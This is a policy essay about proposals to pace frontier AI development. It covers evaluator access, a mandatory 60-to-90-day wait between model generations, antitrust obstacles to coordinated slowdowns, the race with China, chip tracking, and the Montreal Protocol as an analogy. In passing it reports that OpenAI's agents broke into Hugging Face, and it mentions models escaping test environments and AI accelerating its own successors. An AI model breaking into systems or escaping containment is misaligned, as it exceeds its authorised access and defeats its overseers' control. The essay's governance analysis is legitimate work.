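| Amodei's proposed law, November | A wait of 60 to 90 days between generations | Evaluators, tests and audits | An order to stop training or release | American companies at or near the frontier |

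The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked Washington to support work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted "the option to buy time", not a slowdown itself (Reece, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They gave up little by endorsing it, but they effectively admitted that they didn't yet have the tools to slow down together.

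In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested a way to verify such a slowdown. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of ongoing access that an employee has. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and help assess how it trains its models. Some bank regulators already place supervisors among a bank's staff in this way. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Anthropic may remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. OpenAI made the same commitment.

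The companies have found this hard to put into practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that they have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. Some evaluators may also have a conflict of interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. These payments give Accenture a reason to be lenient, whereas METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

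The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is weaker. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, describes a 308-word text under which each company should monitor its models, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, accept an external auditor and put a board committee in charge. The accord contains no deadlines, named auditors or consequences for a breach. Its most useful part may be the acknowledgement that turning these measures into law could make sense.

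The agreement with China is also limited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline that the two governments arranged in September for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help contain an accident, but neither government has promised to limit anything.

Companies can opt out of the Accord but not the new audit laws in Illinois and California. But auditors need a standard to judge a company's conduct against, and so far the companies have largely written their own. Under SB 53, a California safety law that took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. That is a small fine for Anthropic, which earned that much every eight minutes in the third quarter. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one, its Responsible Scaling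 Policy, for its real decisions.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would make a company wait after training a model much more capable than its predecessors before using it to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the wait would last 60 to 90 days and that a regulator could extend it. The regulator could also block the training or release of any model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

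The wait limits how often an AI can help build its own successor. Even if AI made training instant, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, and a 60-day wait only six. But the rule wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be, and older models could keep doing research during the wait. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements that each fall below the threshold.

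Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. It has also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of restraint than the summer's pauses, which followed visible failures.

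It is still a small step, and rivals didn't follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic itself released two new frontier models in November. It adds that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law.

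Amodei also thinks companies can change one another's incentives without an agreement. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. OpenAI's decision to match the commitment on evaluators is consistent with this. But a company can copy a practice like that without falling behind, whereas it would lose customers if it delayed for long.

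### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a slower pace, even if they are sincere about safety. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without considering whether they did any good. These include price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output. A promise to slow down together could count as a restriction of output. Courts judge other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies that did joint safety research but each chose their own release dates would face much less legal risk.

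The Supreme Court has rejected safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court wouldn't let them justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

Customers have good reason to want this protection. Suppose four companies sell similar AI subscriptions for $200 a month. Each could spend $1 billion on a better model worth $250 a month to customers, and competition forces all four to build it without raising the price. If they agree to wait a year, each company keeps the use of its $1 billion for that year, and each customer loses $600 worth of better service. The companies gain from the delay whether or not it makes anyone safer. They can afford to slow down together because customers have nowhere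 else to go, which is also why cartels are profitable.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September, seeking an injunction and three times their losses. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says they claim that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they have no leaked documents. Their evidence is that Amodei proposed coordination and other leaders agreed, all in public. Two days after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, a colleague of his confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

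*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's earlier request for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By October, companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like digging a moat. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

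Other officials were more open to cooperation but still saw no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. He mentioned a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy might cover a warning about a model that escapes its test environment, but probably not an agreement on when to train the next model. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts surveyed opposed an exemption and wanted official guidance instead. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

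Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the legal risk may still deter laboratories from testing jointly or sharing information, even when the benefits are clear. Guidance could probably solve that problem. Agreeing on a delay is harder, but legislation could remove the need for an agreement by, for example, requiring every company to wait 90 days. The government would then decide how long companies wait, and it has less to gain from a needless delay than they do.

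### Would rivals overtake the careful companies?

A national law would cover every American company, but not those abroad. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it bought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. In the second, according to Freedom Bunker, he estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A one- or two-year delay would use up all of it, unless something slowed Chinese companies too.

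Amodei wants to hold China back by restricting exports of advanced chips and cracking down on distillation, in which a company trains its model on a better model's answers. Chinese progress may partly depend on American progress anyway. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, because a country that can catch up with the frontier might not be able to push it much further.

An agreement with China would be better, but both governments are suspicious. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump replied to the first essay that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of AI races by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leading country would pause,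 but the country behind would use the pause to sprint ahead. Restricting the second country's chips doesn't change that. It stops sprinting only when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe. If the model is right, telling China what went wrong at Hugging Face could do more to bring about an agreement than another export ban.

Tracking chips could also help verify an agreement. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, nearly all of which are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. A government that knew where the chips were would know who could train such a model. Amodei supports three American bills on chip exports, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location.

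Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. The New Indian Express compares this problem with nuclear treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, and the SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering customers' questions. Better algorithms also weaken any limit on chips. If they halve the computing power needed each year, after three years a company can train the same model with an eighth of the chips. A credible limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore need inspectors inside the data centres as well, and both governments would have to admit them.

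### Who would write the rules, and what would delay cost?

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had already argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and benefit from it. Anthropic pays Accenture about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. A challenger with $1 billion in revenue would spend 20% of it on the same service.

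Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, and by charging for evaluators in proportion to revenue. They could also have a public body choose the evaluators. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, makes a complaint that is harder to answer. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does want regulators to follow clear procedures and states to remain free to pass stricter laws, but neither would stop a government from using that power to favour companies it likes.

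Delaying AI would also let people die whom it could have saved. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year. Postponing that by a year would mean 10 million more deaths, which equals the expected number from a 1 in 800 chance of killing all 8 billion people. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will reasonably see only the deaths from delay.

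### How rules changed the market for CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that an industry can come to profit from a restriction. It limited CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, had researched substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, because they would have cost more and few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal.

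Suppose CFCs sell for $1 a kilogram and a substitute costs $3 to make. The substitute has no market unless CFCs are banned. A company that has done the research can then sell it for $4 and may earn more per kilogram than it did from CFCs. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, so supporting limits didn't put the company at risk.

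The treaty also had the four parts of a stable agreement. It set limits in tonnes, first halving production and later ending it. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out costly, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scientists can detect cheating from air samples. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

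Countries had strong reasons to comply even if others didn't. The US government estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

AI differs from CFCs most in how much a cheater could gain. A secret CFC factory gained some extra sales, while a company or country that secretly built a superintelligence might gain a permanent lead. Frontier AI is also nearly all of Anthropic's business, and air sampling can't detect a better algorithm the way it can detect CFCs.

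Governments could recreate some of the other conditions. If the law required companies to prove that a model was safe before they trained its successor, the company with the best alignment research could move first, and safety research would become as valuable as DuPont's work on substitutes. That company would probably lobby for the law out of self-interest, as DuPont did, but the law could still be good. Governments could also copy the trade restrictions by letting chipmakers sell advanced chips only to companies that accept the limits and admit inspectors. Joining would then be profitable as long as outsiders couldn't make comparable chips.
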